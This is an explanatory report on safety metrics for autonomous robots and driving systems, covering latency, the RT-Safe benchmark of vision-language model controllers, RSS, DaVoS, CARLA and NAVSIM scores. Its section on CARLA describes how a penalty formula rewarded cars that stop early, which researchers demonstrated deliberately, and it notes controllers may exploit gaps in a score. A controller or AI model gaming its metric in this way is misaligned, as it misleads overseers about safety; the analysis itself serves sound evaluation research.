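| Robot A, 99th percentile | 400 ms | 0.60 m | 1.35 m |
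| Robot B, always | 120 ms | 0.18 m | 0.93 m |

If a worker steps out 0.9 m ahead, Robot A stops in time in at least half of cases and Robot B never does. At 1.2 m, Robot B always stops in time, while Robot A fails in at least 1% of cases. Which robot has the safer latency depends on how close people come, so neither the median nor the 99th percentile is enough to decide.

How much delay is acceptable also depends on the application and, for a vehicle, its speed. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 8 metres in 400 ms, but the same delay makes no difference for a program that revises a sepsis patient's doses every four hours.

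### RT-Safe: paused and running simulations

Many simulators pause while the controller computes its next action, which hides the effect of latency. Xu and colleagues built the RT-Safe benchmark (October 2026) to measure it. A simulated delivery robot follows 36 routes through five cities, among pedestrians, vehicles and movable objects. At each step it receives camera images and a text description of its position and next waypoint, then chooses one of 16 actions, each a move, a turn or a wait. In one mode the simulation pauses while the robot decides, and in the other it continues.

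The eight main systems were vision-language models, general-purpose AI models that take in images and text. Here they chose the robot's next action. Their average response times ranged from about 5 to 40 seconds, so they are far slower than most deep reinforcement learning controllers. Each model drove all 36 routes in both modes at the highest density of traffic and pedestrians, for a total of 288 episodes per mode across the eight models.

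| | Paused | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Safe success rate | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per episode | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| … while acting | 3.31 | 6.38 |
| … while deciding | 0 | 34.31 |
| Contacts with trip, oil or water hazards per episode | 1.35 | 1.79 |
| Traffic violations per episode | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Episodes ended by a vehicle collision | 25 | 17 |

Collisions were 12.3 times as frequent in the running simulation, and the number of safe successes fell from 57 to 2, but the success rate did not reflect this. Every failed episode in either mode ended in a collision with a vehicle, and there were slightly fewer such collisions in the running simulation, though the difference could be chance. The overall increase therefore came from less severe contacts, mostly with pedestrians.

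The collision counts need to be interpreted with caution. The simulator can count one long contact several times, so 40 collisions may involve fewer than 40 people. The simulated pedestrians also follow scripts, whereas many real pedestrians would walk around a robot that has stopped to compute its next action.

The prompt also differed between modes. In the running mode, it stated that the world kept moving while the models reasoned and that longer moves increased the risk. In response, the models chose 4-metre moves 15.2% of the time instead of 32.7%, and needed more decisions per episode, during each of which the robot stood in the street. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the moving world and the different prompt. Even so, 84% of the collisions in the running mode happened while the model was deciding, which is impossible when the simulation pauses.

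The ranking of the models also changed. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, had the fewest collisions in the paused simulation (1.22 per episode) but came fifth in the running one (36.64). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from fifth to first, and Claude Sonnet 5 from seventh to second. Grok 4.6 fell from third to last, with 78.36 collisions per episode. A developer who tested only in the paused simulation could have chosen one of the worst models for real use.

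Across all difficulty levels, average latency accounted for 78% of the variation in collisions between models. Latency multiplied by the number of decisions, an estimate of the total time spent deciding, accounted for 93%. This is a correlation across only eight models, but it fits the explanation that robots have more collisions when they spend longer in the street. The choice of denominator matters, as it did for the delivery robots. Grok spent about 41 minutes per episode deciding and Sonnet about 4.5, so Grok had three times as many collisions per episode but only a third as many per minute of deciding.

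### More reasoning, more collisions

Many AI models can spend more computing time before they answer, which often improves the answer. Xu and colleagues tested whether the improvement was worth the delay. When they raised the computing time from the default setting to the highest, collisions while acting fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per episode, so the decisions may have been a little better. But collisions while deciding rose from 34.3 to 56.1 per episode. The success rate barely changed, and no episode was a safe success.

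With more reasoning, Claude Fable's latency rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds and its collisions rose from 18.9 to 64.9 per episode, while its progress per decision increased only from 1.69 to 1.88 metres. However, less reasoning was not always safer. On its lowest reasoning setting, Fable answered in 2.8 seconds but needed twice as many decisions and had 25.3 collisions per episode.

The researchers summarised these tests in a weighted safety score:

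S = −(C + H + 10V) / N

C is the total number of collisions, H is the number of contacts with trip, oil or water hazards, V is the number of traffic violations, and N is the number of episodes. A score closer to zero is better. Every model scored worse at the highest reasoning setting than at the middle one.

Xu and colleagues state that they chose the weight of 10 themselves and did not calibrate it to physical harm. They did not test other weights. A collision with a vehicle adds 1 to the penalty, the same as brushing against a pedestrian, while entering a crossing against the signal adds 10. The formula gives about −6.9 for the paused simulation and −44.3 for the running one when applied to the averages in the table. The running simulation had eight fewer vehicle collisions, which improved its score by less than 0.03 points.

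### Reinforcement learning in RT-Safe

Xu and colleagues also used RT-Safe to train controllers from recorded episodes. They started with a small vision-language model, Qwen3.5-4B, and gave every version a fixed delay of 3 seconds per decision. They trained one version to imitate a planning program that had the exact positions and speeds of pedestrians. They trained two others with offline reinforcement learning, using a reward that subtracted 10 points for a collision while the controller was acting, 5 for one while it was deciding, and 0.1 for every second. Each version then drove 32 episodes at the easiest setting, in cities not used in its training.

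| Method | Success rate | Collisions per 100 m | Vehicle collisions per episode | Progress per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, instructions only | 25.0% | 17.8 | 0.31 | 0.62 m |
| Imitation | 87.5% | 6.7 | 0.12 | 2.08 m |
| Reinforcement learning, planner's episodes | 78.1% | 3.7 | 0.22 | 3.25 m |
| Reinforcement learning, planner's and own episodes | 87.5% | 2.0 | 0.12 | 2.94 m |

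The delay was the same for every method, so faster decisions cannot explain the improvement. The controllers trained by reinforcement learning made more progress per decision, with fewer pauses among pedestrians, and collided less while moving. Adding episodes from the controller's own driving helped further, perhaps because those episodes included situations that the planning program rarely got into. But the best controller had as many vehicle collisions as the imitating controller, about four in 32 episodes.

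### The responsibility-sensitive safe distance

Some safety measures build latency into their formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a model called *responsibility-sensitive safety*, or RSS. One of its rules defines how far a car must stay behind another:

d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B))

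v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst reasonable behaviour, in which the front car suddenly brakes at the maximum rate B, while the rear car speeds up at rate a until its response time is over and then brakes at only the minimum rate b. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

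Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The safe distance is 40.4 m for a response time of 0.5 seconds and 56.5 m for 1 second. The car would cover 10 m in the extra half-second at constant speed, but the safe distance grows by 16.1 m because the car may also accelerate during the delay and then need more distance to stop.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that responds as the model requires will never hit the car in front, provided that car brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the model. Such proofs establish what follows from the assumptions, but do not test whether cars that follow the rule crash less often. If B is too low, a real car may brake harder and the guarantee fails, but if B is infinite, the rear car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which would make normal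 traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set such values.

### A safety score for vehicle computers

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Safety Score*, used RSS to judge whether a car's computer is fast enough. For a given situation, they write the safe distance as a function of the computer's response time t:

d_min = αt² + βt + γ

The numbers α, β and γ depend on the speeds and on the assumed acceleration and braking. The *response time window*, θ, is the response time at which the safe distance equals the actual distance d. The score is then

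score = σ × [α(θ² − t²) + β(θ − t)] if t < θ

and the same with η in place of σ if t is longer. The expression in square brackets equals d − d_min, the number of metres to spare, or the shortfall if it is negative. Users choose the reward σ and the penalty η. Zhao and colleagues use 0.05 and 0.1 as an example, so that a shortfall counts twice as much as a surplus.

For the two cars at 20 m/s, α is 1.5, β is 30 and γ is 25. If the gap is 50 m, the response time window is 0.80 seconds. A response time of 0.5 seconds leaves 9.6 m to spare and scores 0.48, while one of 1 second leaves the car 6.5 m short and scores −0.65. The score has no fixed scale or threshold for safety, so it is useful mainly for comparing computers in the same situation.

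It assumes that RSS describes the danger correctly and that the car makes the right decision once the computer has finished. A fast computer that fails to recognise a pedestrian could still score well. The results also depend on the user's choice of σ and η.

In one test, Zhao and colleagues compared five ways of dividing the software between a car's processors. A different one came out best depending on whether they used the safety score, tail latency, average latency or maximum latency. They conclude that the usual latency measures are misleading, but the disagreement alone can't establish which measure is right without a comparison to something independent, such as collisions. In the longer 2019 version, they state that the score agreed with the probability of collision in a simulator, but they give no figures, and neither version compares the score with actual crashes.

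### DaVoS

The DaVoS score of He and colleagues compares two distances: how far the car can travel along its planned path before the first predicted conflict, and how far it will travel before a new decision can take effect. The difference is the *slack*:

M = D − (S × o + ½ × a × o²)

D is the distance to the predicted conflict, S the speed, a the acceleration and o the end-to-end latency. (If the car is braking and would stop within the delay, the calculation ends when it stops.) An S-shaped function then turns the slack into a score between 0 and 100:

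score = 100 / (1 + e^(−M/d₀))

The scale d₀ is a distance that sets how quickly the score changes. Suppose a car is moving at a constant 20 m/s, a conflict is predicted 30 m ahead, and d₀ is 10 m. With a latency of 0.5 seconds, the car travels 10 m before it can react, so the slack is 20 m and the score is about 88. With a latency of 1 second, the slack is 10 m and the score is about 73. At 1.5 seconds, the slack is zero and the score is 50.

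These scores are not probabilities. With the 100 m scale used in the examples by He and colleagues, the first two become 55 and 52. He and colleagues stress that scores are comparable only for the same scenarios, scale and definition of a conflict. They also recommend adding safety margins by reducing D and increasing the speed, acceleration and latency according to how much each varies in practice.

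DaVoS leaves out the distance the car needs to stop after it reacts. If the conflict is a stationary obstacle 30 m away, a car travelling at 20 m/s with a latency of 0.5 seconds has 20 m left when it starts to brake. Even braking at 8 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s (32 km/h) unless it could steer around it. Its score just before was 88. He et al. acknowledge that judging whether the car can still avoid a conflict after the delay requires further modelling.

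The score also depends on the car's predictions. If the software misses a pedestrian, it predicts no conflict and the score stays high. When the predictions are right, they can give earlier warning. In one of two invented highway examples, DaVoS fell before another car cut in because the software predicted the manoeuvre. A score using time to collision, the time until two vehicles meet if they continue as they are, did not fall beforehand because it considered only the car already in the lane. He and colleagues illustrate DaVoS only with these two examples and have not checked it against crashes.

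### Learning to act under delay

Delay also makes reinforcement learning harder. The next state depends partly on earlier commands that have not yet taken effect, whereas in a Markov decision process it depends only on the current state and action. If Robot B decides every 40 ms and has a latency of 120 ms, three commands are always pending. A controller that ignores them may see that the robot is still too far left, steer right again and overshoot.

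The most direct remedy for delay is to add recent observations and actions to the state. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, describes this as a widely used approach for delays that are constant or have a known limit. But the number of possible states grows quickly as the delay gets longer. With three possible actions, three pending commands have 27 combinations and ten have 59,049. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) notes that the controller therefore needs more training data for longer delays. Several newer methods reduce this problem for the *critic*, the network that estimates returns during training, but the controller still has to handle the enlarged state. The same paper proposes a more compact state representation for both the critic and the controller.

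Another approach is to predict the current state from old information. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026) does this with a learned model for a robot that follows another robot's movements over a connection with random delays. Prediction avoids an ever longer history, but the controller depends on its accuracy. *Mind the Execution Gap* (2026) identifies a further group of methods, which correct for random or partly unknown delays during learning.

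With *asynchronous inference*, the robot carries on with actions it has already planned while it computes the next ones. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) studies controllers that plan a block of k actions at a time and receive observations d steps late. It proves that the value such a controller loses, compared with the best one without delay, is at most

ω / (1 − γ^(k − d))

Here γ is the discount factor and ω measures how much performance even an ideal controller would lose to the delay. With γ = 0.99 and blocks of 20 actions, the limit is about 7ω for a delay of 5 steps and 20ω for a delay of 15. Standard learning methods can therefore work well if an ideal controller would lose little performance to the delay and the delay is short compared with the block. But the limit applies only to lost reward, and a controller that loses little reward can still cause a serious collision.

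A controller trained with a fixed delay, like those in RT-Safe, may behave differently when the delay varies. Testers should therefore reproduce the actual machine's full range of latencies, including rare slow decisions and any bursts of them.

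## Combining the measures into one score

Robot A delivers more parcels than Robot B but also has more contacts. An operator who can buy only one model has to decide how many extra deliveries would make up for one extra contact. This number is an *exchange rate* between performance and safety. Any formula that combines several measures into a *composite score* sets such a rate, even if its designers never thought about it.

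Developers can add the measures, multiply them, set pass-or-fail limits, rank them by priority, or report them side by side without combining them. In the calculations below, performance is the success rate, which is 96.0% for A and 82.0% for B. Safety is one minus the violation rate, which gives 94.0% for A and 99.0% for B.

### Weighted sums

The simplest composite score is a weighted sum:

score = (1 − w) × success rate + w × (1 − violation rate)

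The weight w on safety lies between 0 and 1. With equal weights, Robot A scores 0.950 and Robot B scores 0.905. With w = 0.8, A scores 0.944 and B scores 0.956. The two robots score the same at w = 0.14/0.19, or about 0.74.

The exchange rate, w / (1 − w), is the number of points of success rate that make up for one point of violation rate. It is 1 with equal weights and 4 with a safety weight of 0.8. At the break-even weight it is 2.8, which also follows from the log, because A made 140 more deliveries than B and had 50 more episodes with a contact, or 2.8 extra deliveries per extra episode with a contact. An operator who would give up more than 2.8 deliveries to avoid one such episode should choose B. Most people would find this trade-off easier to judge than whether the safety weight should be 0.7 or 0.8.

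The ranking depends on what counts as a violation. If only strikes on people count, A has two and B has six, so A is better on both measures and ranks above B at every weight. When the safety weight is above about 0.988, the robot that never leaves its charging dock ranks first, so a very high weight doesn't guarantee a sensible choice.

Measures in different units also need a common scale, and the choice of scale changes how much of one measure offsets a loss in another. Suppose a developer turns latency into a score by dividing it by a budget and subtracting the result from 1. With a budget of 200 ms, Robot A's median latency scores 0.75 and Robot B's scores 0.40. With a budget of 1,000 ms, they score 0.95 and 0.88. The gap shrinks to a fifth of its size, which has the same effect on the ranking as cutting the weight on latency to a fifth.

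*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) scores driving controllers with a weighted sum. The success rate, which counts only trips without a collision or traffic violation, has a weight of 0.8, and average speed, as a share of the maximum allowed, has a weight of 0.2. In a test with two sets of traffic lights and dense traffic, a rule-based controller that collided in 3% of episodes scored 0.83, and a learned one that collided in 26% scored 0.84. The scores varied by almost 0.1, so the two controllers effectively tied despite their very different collision rates, which makes the score a poor guide to safety.

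The published figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula. The learned controller succeeded in 74% of episodes, so it could reach a score of 0.84 only if its average speed was about 1.2 times the maximum. Either it exceeded the maximum speed or the researchers calculated the scores differently.

### Products

Multiplying success rate by safety gives 0.96 × 0.94 = 0.902 for Robot A and 0.82 × 0.99 = 0.812 for Robot B. The robot in the dock scores zero. The main advantage of a product is that a high score on one measure cannot offset a complete failure on another.

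In a product score, the trade-off between violations and success depends on the robot's success rate and safety. A one-point increase in violation rate lowers the score as much as a drop of (success rate / safety) points in success rate, which is 1.02 points for A and 0.83 for B. For a robot that succeeds 20% of the time and avoids contact in 90% of episodes, it is 0.22. A product therefore gives contacts the least weight for the robots that succeed least often. Designers can increase this weight by raising safety to a power greater than 1. B scores higher than A once the exponent exceeds about 3.04.

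The score also depends on whether testers multiply success and safety before or after averaging over episodes. In a single episode, each is 1 or 0, so their product is 1 only if the robot delivers without a contact. The average of these products is the safe success rate, which is 92.0% for A and 81.5% for B. Multiplying average success by average safety gives A only 90.2%, because its 20 episodes with both a contact and a failed delivery lower both averages.

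### Gates and priority orders

A *gate* is a pass-or-fail limit. If the operator accepts a violation rate of at most 1%, Robot A fails however many deliveries it makes, and Robot B passes exactly at the limit. A robot with no contacts gets no more credit for safety than B, because a gate doesn't reward reductions below the limit. Gates suit requirements with a defensible threshold, such as a legal limit, but they encourage developers to stop improving safety once their robot passes.

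A *strict priority order* compares controllers on the most important measure and uses the next one only to break ties. Even a tiny reduction in violations then outweighs any gain in performance. If the violation rate comes first, the dock robot beats B, and B beats A. If strikes on people come first, the dock robot still wins, but A beats B. There are so few strikes that the evidence for this order of the two working robots would be very weak.

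Driving researchers call a set of rules in priority order a *rulebook*. Each rule scores how badly a planned path breaks it, and the planner compares two paths by the most important rule on which their scores differ. Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a car that can avoid her only by crossing a solid line. If the rule against hitting people ranks above the rule against crossing lines, the planner crosses the line. The designers don't have to decide how many line crossings equal one injury, and no number of minor violations can outweigh a collision.

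This works well when the important rules usually end in a tie, as when neither path hits anyone, but badly when the top rule concerns a probability. A path with a collision risk of 10 in a million would beat one with a risk of 11 in a million, even if it took an hour longer. Designers can treat such small differences as ties, but to set the threshold they must again judge how much extra risk is acceptable to save an hour.

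### Trade-off curves

Developers can also plot performance against safety and leave the choice to the reader. The useful controllers are those on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning that no other controller is better than they are on one measure and at least as good on the other. With the violation rate as the safety measure, the dock robot, Robot B and Robot A are all on the frontier.

The slopes between them show which exchange rates favour which robot. Moving from the dock robot to B adds 82 points to the success rate and one point to the violation rate. Moving from B to A adds 14 points to the success rate and five to the violation rate, or 2.8 points of success for each point of violation. B is therefore the best choice for anyone who thinks avoiding a contact is worth between 2.8 and 82 deliveries. This range is wide enough that many operators could agree on B without agreeing on a weight.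 If the safety measure is strikes on people instead, B is no longer on the frontier, because A delivers more and hits fewer people.

| Method | Robot A | Robot B | Points of success rate that offset one point of violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | **0.950** | 0.905 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, safety weight 0.8 | 0.944 | **0.956** | 4 |
| Product | **0.902** | 0.812 | about 0.8 to 1 |
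| Gate at a 1% violation rate | rejected | **accepted** | no number at the limit, zero elsewhere |
| Priority order, violation rate first | second | **first** | no number is enough |
| Trade-off curve | on the frontier | on the frontier | the reader decides |

### The CARLA driving score

The best-known composite score for simulated driving comes from the leaderboard of the CARLA simulator, a public competition. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the driving score for a route is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by an infraction penalty. The penalty starts at 1 and shrinks by a fixed factor with every infraction:

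penalty (version 2.0) = product of pⱼ^nⱼ

Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and pⱼ is the factor for that type. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaced this with

penalty (version 2.1) = 1 / (1 + sum of cⱼnⱼ)

where cⱼ is a coefficient that is larger for more serious infractions.

| Infraction | Factor p in 2.0 | Coefficient c in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
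| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Blocked in a scenario for four minutes | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Both versions also penalise slow driving and give no credit for distance driven off the road.

Under either formula, a car that completes its route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that drives faultlessly but stops halfway. One pedestrian collision lowers the score as much as four missed stop signs in version 2.1 (1.00 = 4 × 0.25) and about 3.1 in version 2.0. In both versions, waiting too long behind an obstacle carries the same penalty as running a red light. CARLA orders the infractions by severity, but the criteria include no justification for these ratios, and a light touch counts the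 same as a fatal impact. Designers could take the weights from injury data instead.

The leaderboard's overall driving score is the average of the route scores. Suppose a car completes one route with a penalty of 0.1 and stops a tenth of the way along another with no infractions. It scores 10 on each, so its overall score is 10. Multiplying its average completion (55%) by its average penalty (0.55) would give about 30.

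### Why stopping early paid

The incentive to stop early in version 2.0 follows from the way its penalties multiply.

Zimmerlin (2024), in *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning*, derived the best place to stop. Let x be the share of the route driven, L the route's length in kilometres and I the average penalty factor per kilometre. A car that hits one pedestrian every kilometre and commits no other infraction has I = 0.5. If infractions occur at a constant rate, the expected score is approximately

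S(x) = 100 · x · I^(xL)

The factor x grows as the car drives on, while I^(xL) shrinks. To find the maximum, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

ln S = ln 100 + ln x + xL ln I

1/x + L ln I = 0

x = −1 / (L ln I)

The second derivative, −1/x², is negative, so this is a maximum. If the result is 1 or more, the car should finish the route. Multiplying x by L gives the best distance, −1/ln I kilometres, which doesn't depend on the length of the route.

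The official test routes average 10.3 km, so stopping early raises the score whenever I is below e^(−1/10.3), or about 0.907. A car whose only infractions are pedestrian collisions reaches this threshold at one collision every 7.1 km. Zimmerlin's driving system had an estimated I of 0.43, so it would score highest by stopping after 1.18 km, or 11.5% of the route.

In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) made a car stop early on 20 long validation routes by setting its target speed to zero after about a kilometre. The driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10 even though the system had not learned to drive any better, and route completion fell from 68.5% to 11.5%. The best entry on the official leaderboard had a driving score of 6.9 and completed 18.1% of its routes. The researchers concluded that every high-scoring entry was stopping early,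 deliberately or not.

The size of this problem depends on route length. Bench2Drive, another benchmark in the same simulator, uses the older penalty factors on routes of about 150 metres. On routes that short, a car would raise its score by stopping early only if it hit roughly ten pedestrians per kilometre.

### Two repairs

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed replacing the total penalty with the penalty per kilometre:

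normalised score = 100 · x · I

This increases linearly with x, so finishing is always the best strategy. Zimmerlin tested the normalised score on a slightly different version of the system, multiplying each penalty factor by 0.2 to keep the normalised scores in a similar range to the originals. Stopping early raised the original score from 0.70 to 4.81 but lowered the normalised score from 5.02 to 0.98. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) adopted the normalised score for the long validation routes but kept the official score for shorter routes, where the distortion is smaller.

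CARLA's version 2.1 solves the problem differently. If a car collects infractions with a total coefficient of k per kilometre, its score is

S(x) = 100x / (1 + kLx)

The derivative is 100 / (1 + kLx)², which is always positive. At a constant infraction rate, driving further therefore always raises the score.

The incentive to stop early can return when the infraction rate is not constant along the route. A car that has driven 90% of its route without an infraction has a score of 90. If it finishes the route but hits a pedestrian at the last crossing, its score falls to 50. A developer who knew that the crossing was difficult would gain by parking the car before it.

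The new formula also makes each further collision remove a smaller proportion of the remaining score. In version 2.0, every pedestrian collision halves the remaining score, whereas in version 2.1 the first halves it, the second removes a third of what is left and the tenth removes an eleventh. This change gives the car a reason to keep driving, as an invented example shows. A car on a 10 km route hits one pedestrian per kilometre, and either stops after the first collision or drives to the end and hits ten pedestrians.

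| Formula | Stops after 1 km, one person hit | Drives 10 km, ten people hit |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| Normalised score | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| Version 2.1 | 5.0 | 9.1 |

The newer formulas are better for comparing driving skill, because the car drives equally badly in both cases and should not score higher for stopping. For measuring harm, version 2.0 ranks the cases better, since a car that has just hit someone ought to stop. For a developer who uses the driving score as a safety score, the latest formula is therefore worse than the old one.

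Counting total infractions can also obscure an improvement. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* used the version 2.1 formula to test a driving system with an added collision detector. Training the system from scratch with the detector gave 1.583 collisions per kilometre, the lowest rate in the study, and a driving score of 4.88. Fine-tuning an existing system gave 1.609 collisions per kilometre but a higher score, 5.07. The researchers attribute the lower score to infractions other than collisions. The system trained from scratch also drove 7% further and so had more collisions in total (about 177 compared with 168), which probably lowered its score too.

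### NAVSIM

NAVSIM scores a planned path instead of a whole drive. The system under test receives a recorded traffic scene and plans four seconds of driving. A simulator then moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* therefore classifies the first version of NAVSIM as an open-loop test with simulation-based measures.

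The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS. *FlowR2A* (2026) gives the formula:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

Each part lies between 0 and 1:

- NC (no at-fault collisions) is a gate for collisions that are the car's fault. *MORE* (2026) notes that hitting a static object has a softer penalty.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is a gate for staying on the drivable surface.
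- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, compared with an estimate of how far the car could safely have gone.
- TTC checks that the time to collision stays above a threshold.
- C (comfort) limits acceleration and sudden changes in acceleration.

A car that passes every check and makes 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.917. If it hits another car and is at fault, it scores zero. A car that makes no progress but is otherwise faultless scores 7/12, or 0.583, so the score gives considerable credit for doing nothing.

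Within a scene, no amount of progress can make up for an at-fault crash with a moving vehicle. But the benchmark averages thousands of scenes, so progress in some scenes can offset a crash in another. A crash in a scene that would otherwise have scored 0.917 lowers the average by exactly as much as increasing progress from 80% to 90% in 22 other scenes raises it. A system can therefore crash more often than its predecessor and still score higher if it makes slightly more progress in the other scenes.

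*S2Planner* (2026) warns against recalculating the score from averaged parts, which is the same mistake as multiplying the averages for the delivery robots. For the driving system UniAD, putting the published averages into the formula gives 79.3, whereas the reported score is 83.4. This is probably because a scene with a crash often fails the time-to-collision check too. The official score counts such a scene once, as a zero, but both failures lower the recalculated score.

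### The extended NAVSIM score

The second version of NAVSIM adds two gates, for driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC). It also adds lane keeping (LK) and splits comfort into two measures, HC and EC:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

HC accounts for how the human driver was moving just before the scene, and EC compares the plans made in consecutive scenes. Some gates allow partial credit. According to *FPD-Drive* (2026), DDC is 1 if the car drives less than 2 metres in the wrong direction, 0.5 between 2 and 6 metres, and 0 beyond that.

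The extra terms raise the score for cautious driving. The weight of progress in the average falls from 5/12 to 5/16, so a car that makes no progress but passes every other check now scores 0.688 instead of 0.583.

*CLOVER* (2026) explains that the extended score also waives a penalty if the human driver in the recording committed the same violation. The waiver is reasonable when the human had to cross a line to get round a parked lorry. It is harder to defend if the human simply ran a red light, because the system can do the same without losing points.

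Testing now has two stages. After its first plan, the system must plan again from computer-generated views of the scene, which *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as neural reconstructions of the recorded traffic. The benchmark multiplies the scores of the two stages, so 0.9 in each gives 0.81. Results from the two versions of NAVSIM are therefore not comparable. Even results that share the name EPDMS may differ, because the benchmark's maintainers corrected how it waives penalties. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks scores from before the correction with an asterisk.

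### How well NAVSIM predicts closed-loop driving

The original *NAVSIM* paper (2024) found that PDMS agreed better with closed-loop results in the nuPlan simulator than an older open-loop score did. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that the extended score also correlated strongly with closed-loop results, particularly among learned planners.

Wang and colleagues compared eight driving systems and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDMS and the Bench2Drive driving score. Among the parts of PDMS, progress had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, and at-fault collisions had 0.45. The lower figure doesn't mean that collisions matter less, because all eight systems avoided at-fault collisions in 97.8% to 99.5% of scenes, which leaves little variation to correlate with the driving score. The driving score is route completion multiplied by a penalty, which also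 favors progress as a predictor.

SafeDrive had the best results of the eight systems for collisions, drivable area and time to collision. It ranked third on PDMS but only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving caused by excessive caution, but their data fit this explanation poorly. The two systems that overtook SafeDrive, VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, had made less progress than SafeDrive in NAVSIM, and the scoring protocol used for the comparison leaves slow-driving penalties out of the driving score. Another possibility is that SafeDrive's small errors build up over a longer drive, which a four-second test cannot reveal.

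The choice of protocol alone can change a system's score. Hydra-NeXt scored 65.9 on Bench2Drive when slow driving counted in the driving score, and 73.9 when slow driving was reported separately and the time limit was looser. This eight-point difference is larger than the gap between several of the competing systems.

The composite scores from NAVSIM and Bench2Drive are correlated, so they rank systems similarly. Some agreement is expected because both scores multiply progress by penalties for the same kinds of infraction. The correlation does not show whether a higher score means fewer injuries.

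### A deployment-readiness score

Release decisions need a different kind of score, because the developer has to decide whether a controller is good enough, not whether it beats a rival. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, includes a short program that calculates a "deployment-readiness" score for safety-critical controllers. It has seven gates:

| Gate | Condition |
|---|---|
| Violations | violation rate at most 1% |
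| Interventions | a safety layer changes at most 10% of actions |
| Shadow risk | estimated risk no greater than zero in a trial that logs actions without executing them |
| Tail latency | average of the worst latencies within budget |
| Computing time | at most a quarter of the time between decisions |
| Drift | change in operating conditions below a threshold |
| Reproducibility | score of at least 0.8 |

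The program returns two results. The *hard pass* is true only if the controller passes all seven gates. The *soft score* is the share of gates it passes.

Suppose Robot A passes everything except the violation gate. Its soft score is 6/7, or 0.86. The score would be the same if A had a contact in every episode, because the program doesn't record by how much a controller misses a gate. A third robot that never touches anything but fails on drift and reproducibility scores 5/7, or 0.71, so the soft score ranks the robot with 60 contacts above the robot with none. Oddly, cutting the violation rate from 100% to 1% also adds only as much to the soft score as raising the reproducibility score from 0.79 to 0.80.

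The hard pass avoids these problems and correctly rejects A, but none of its gates tests performance. The program's description lists average reward among its inputs, but the calculation never uses it. A robot that stays in its dock could pass all seven gates and be declared ready for deployment. Adding a minimum success rate would fix this.

Bista presents the program as scaffolding for research, and it returns the result of each gate, so a careful reader can see which one failed. Quoting the soft score alone can mislead, because "86% ready" sounds close to finished even though the missing part may be the only one that concerns harm to people.

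The same textbook defines a "safety score" for a network that uses drones to provide wireless coverage. The score adds weighted points for acceptable latency, packet loss and battery charge, and subtracts points when the safety layer has to change an action. It has no term for collisions, so a drone that crashed after an action the safety layer had approved could keep a perfect score for that step.

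### One number or several

A competition needs a single score to rank its entries, and software that searches through thousands of controller settings needs one to select the best. Anyone deciding whether to release a controller has to weigh the measures against each other, with or without a formula. Writing the formula down before the test makes it harder to choose weights that favour a preferred result. It also lets critics dispute specific weights, for example by proposing a different coefficient if they think that hitting a pedestrian is worse than missing four stop signs.

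The main argument against a single score is that it doesn't show what happened. A CARLA score of 50 can mean a pedestrian collision, four missed stop signs or a faultless drive that ended halfway, and each calls for a different response from the developer. A single formula also uses the same weights everywhere, although contact with a shelf matters more in a warehouse full of glass than in one full of cushions. A controller trained on the score may also exploit whatever the formula leaves out.

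Composite scores are better suited to ranking controllers than to deciding whether to release one. A ranking needs only an order, but a release decision needs a threshold, and a composite score rarely has a natural one. Even the top-ranked controller may be dangerous. For example, under version 2.1, a car that finishes every route but hits a pedestrian on one route in five, which is once every 50 km if routes are 10 km long, averages a driving score of 90. That score may sound high enough for public roads.

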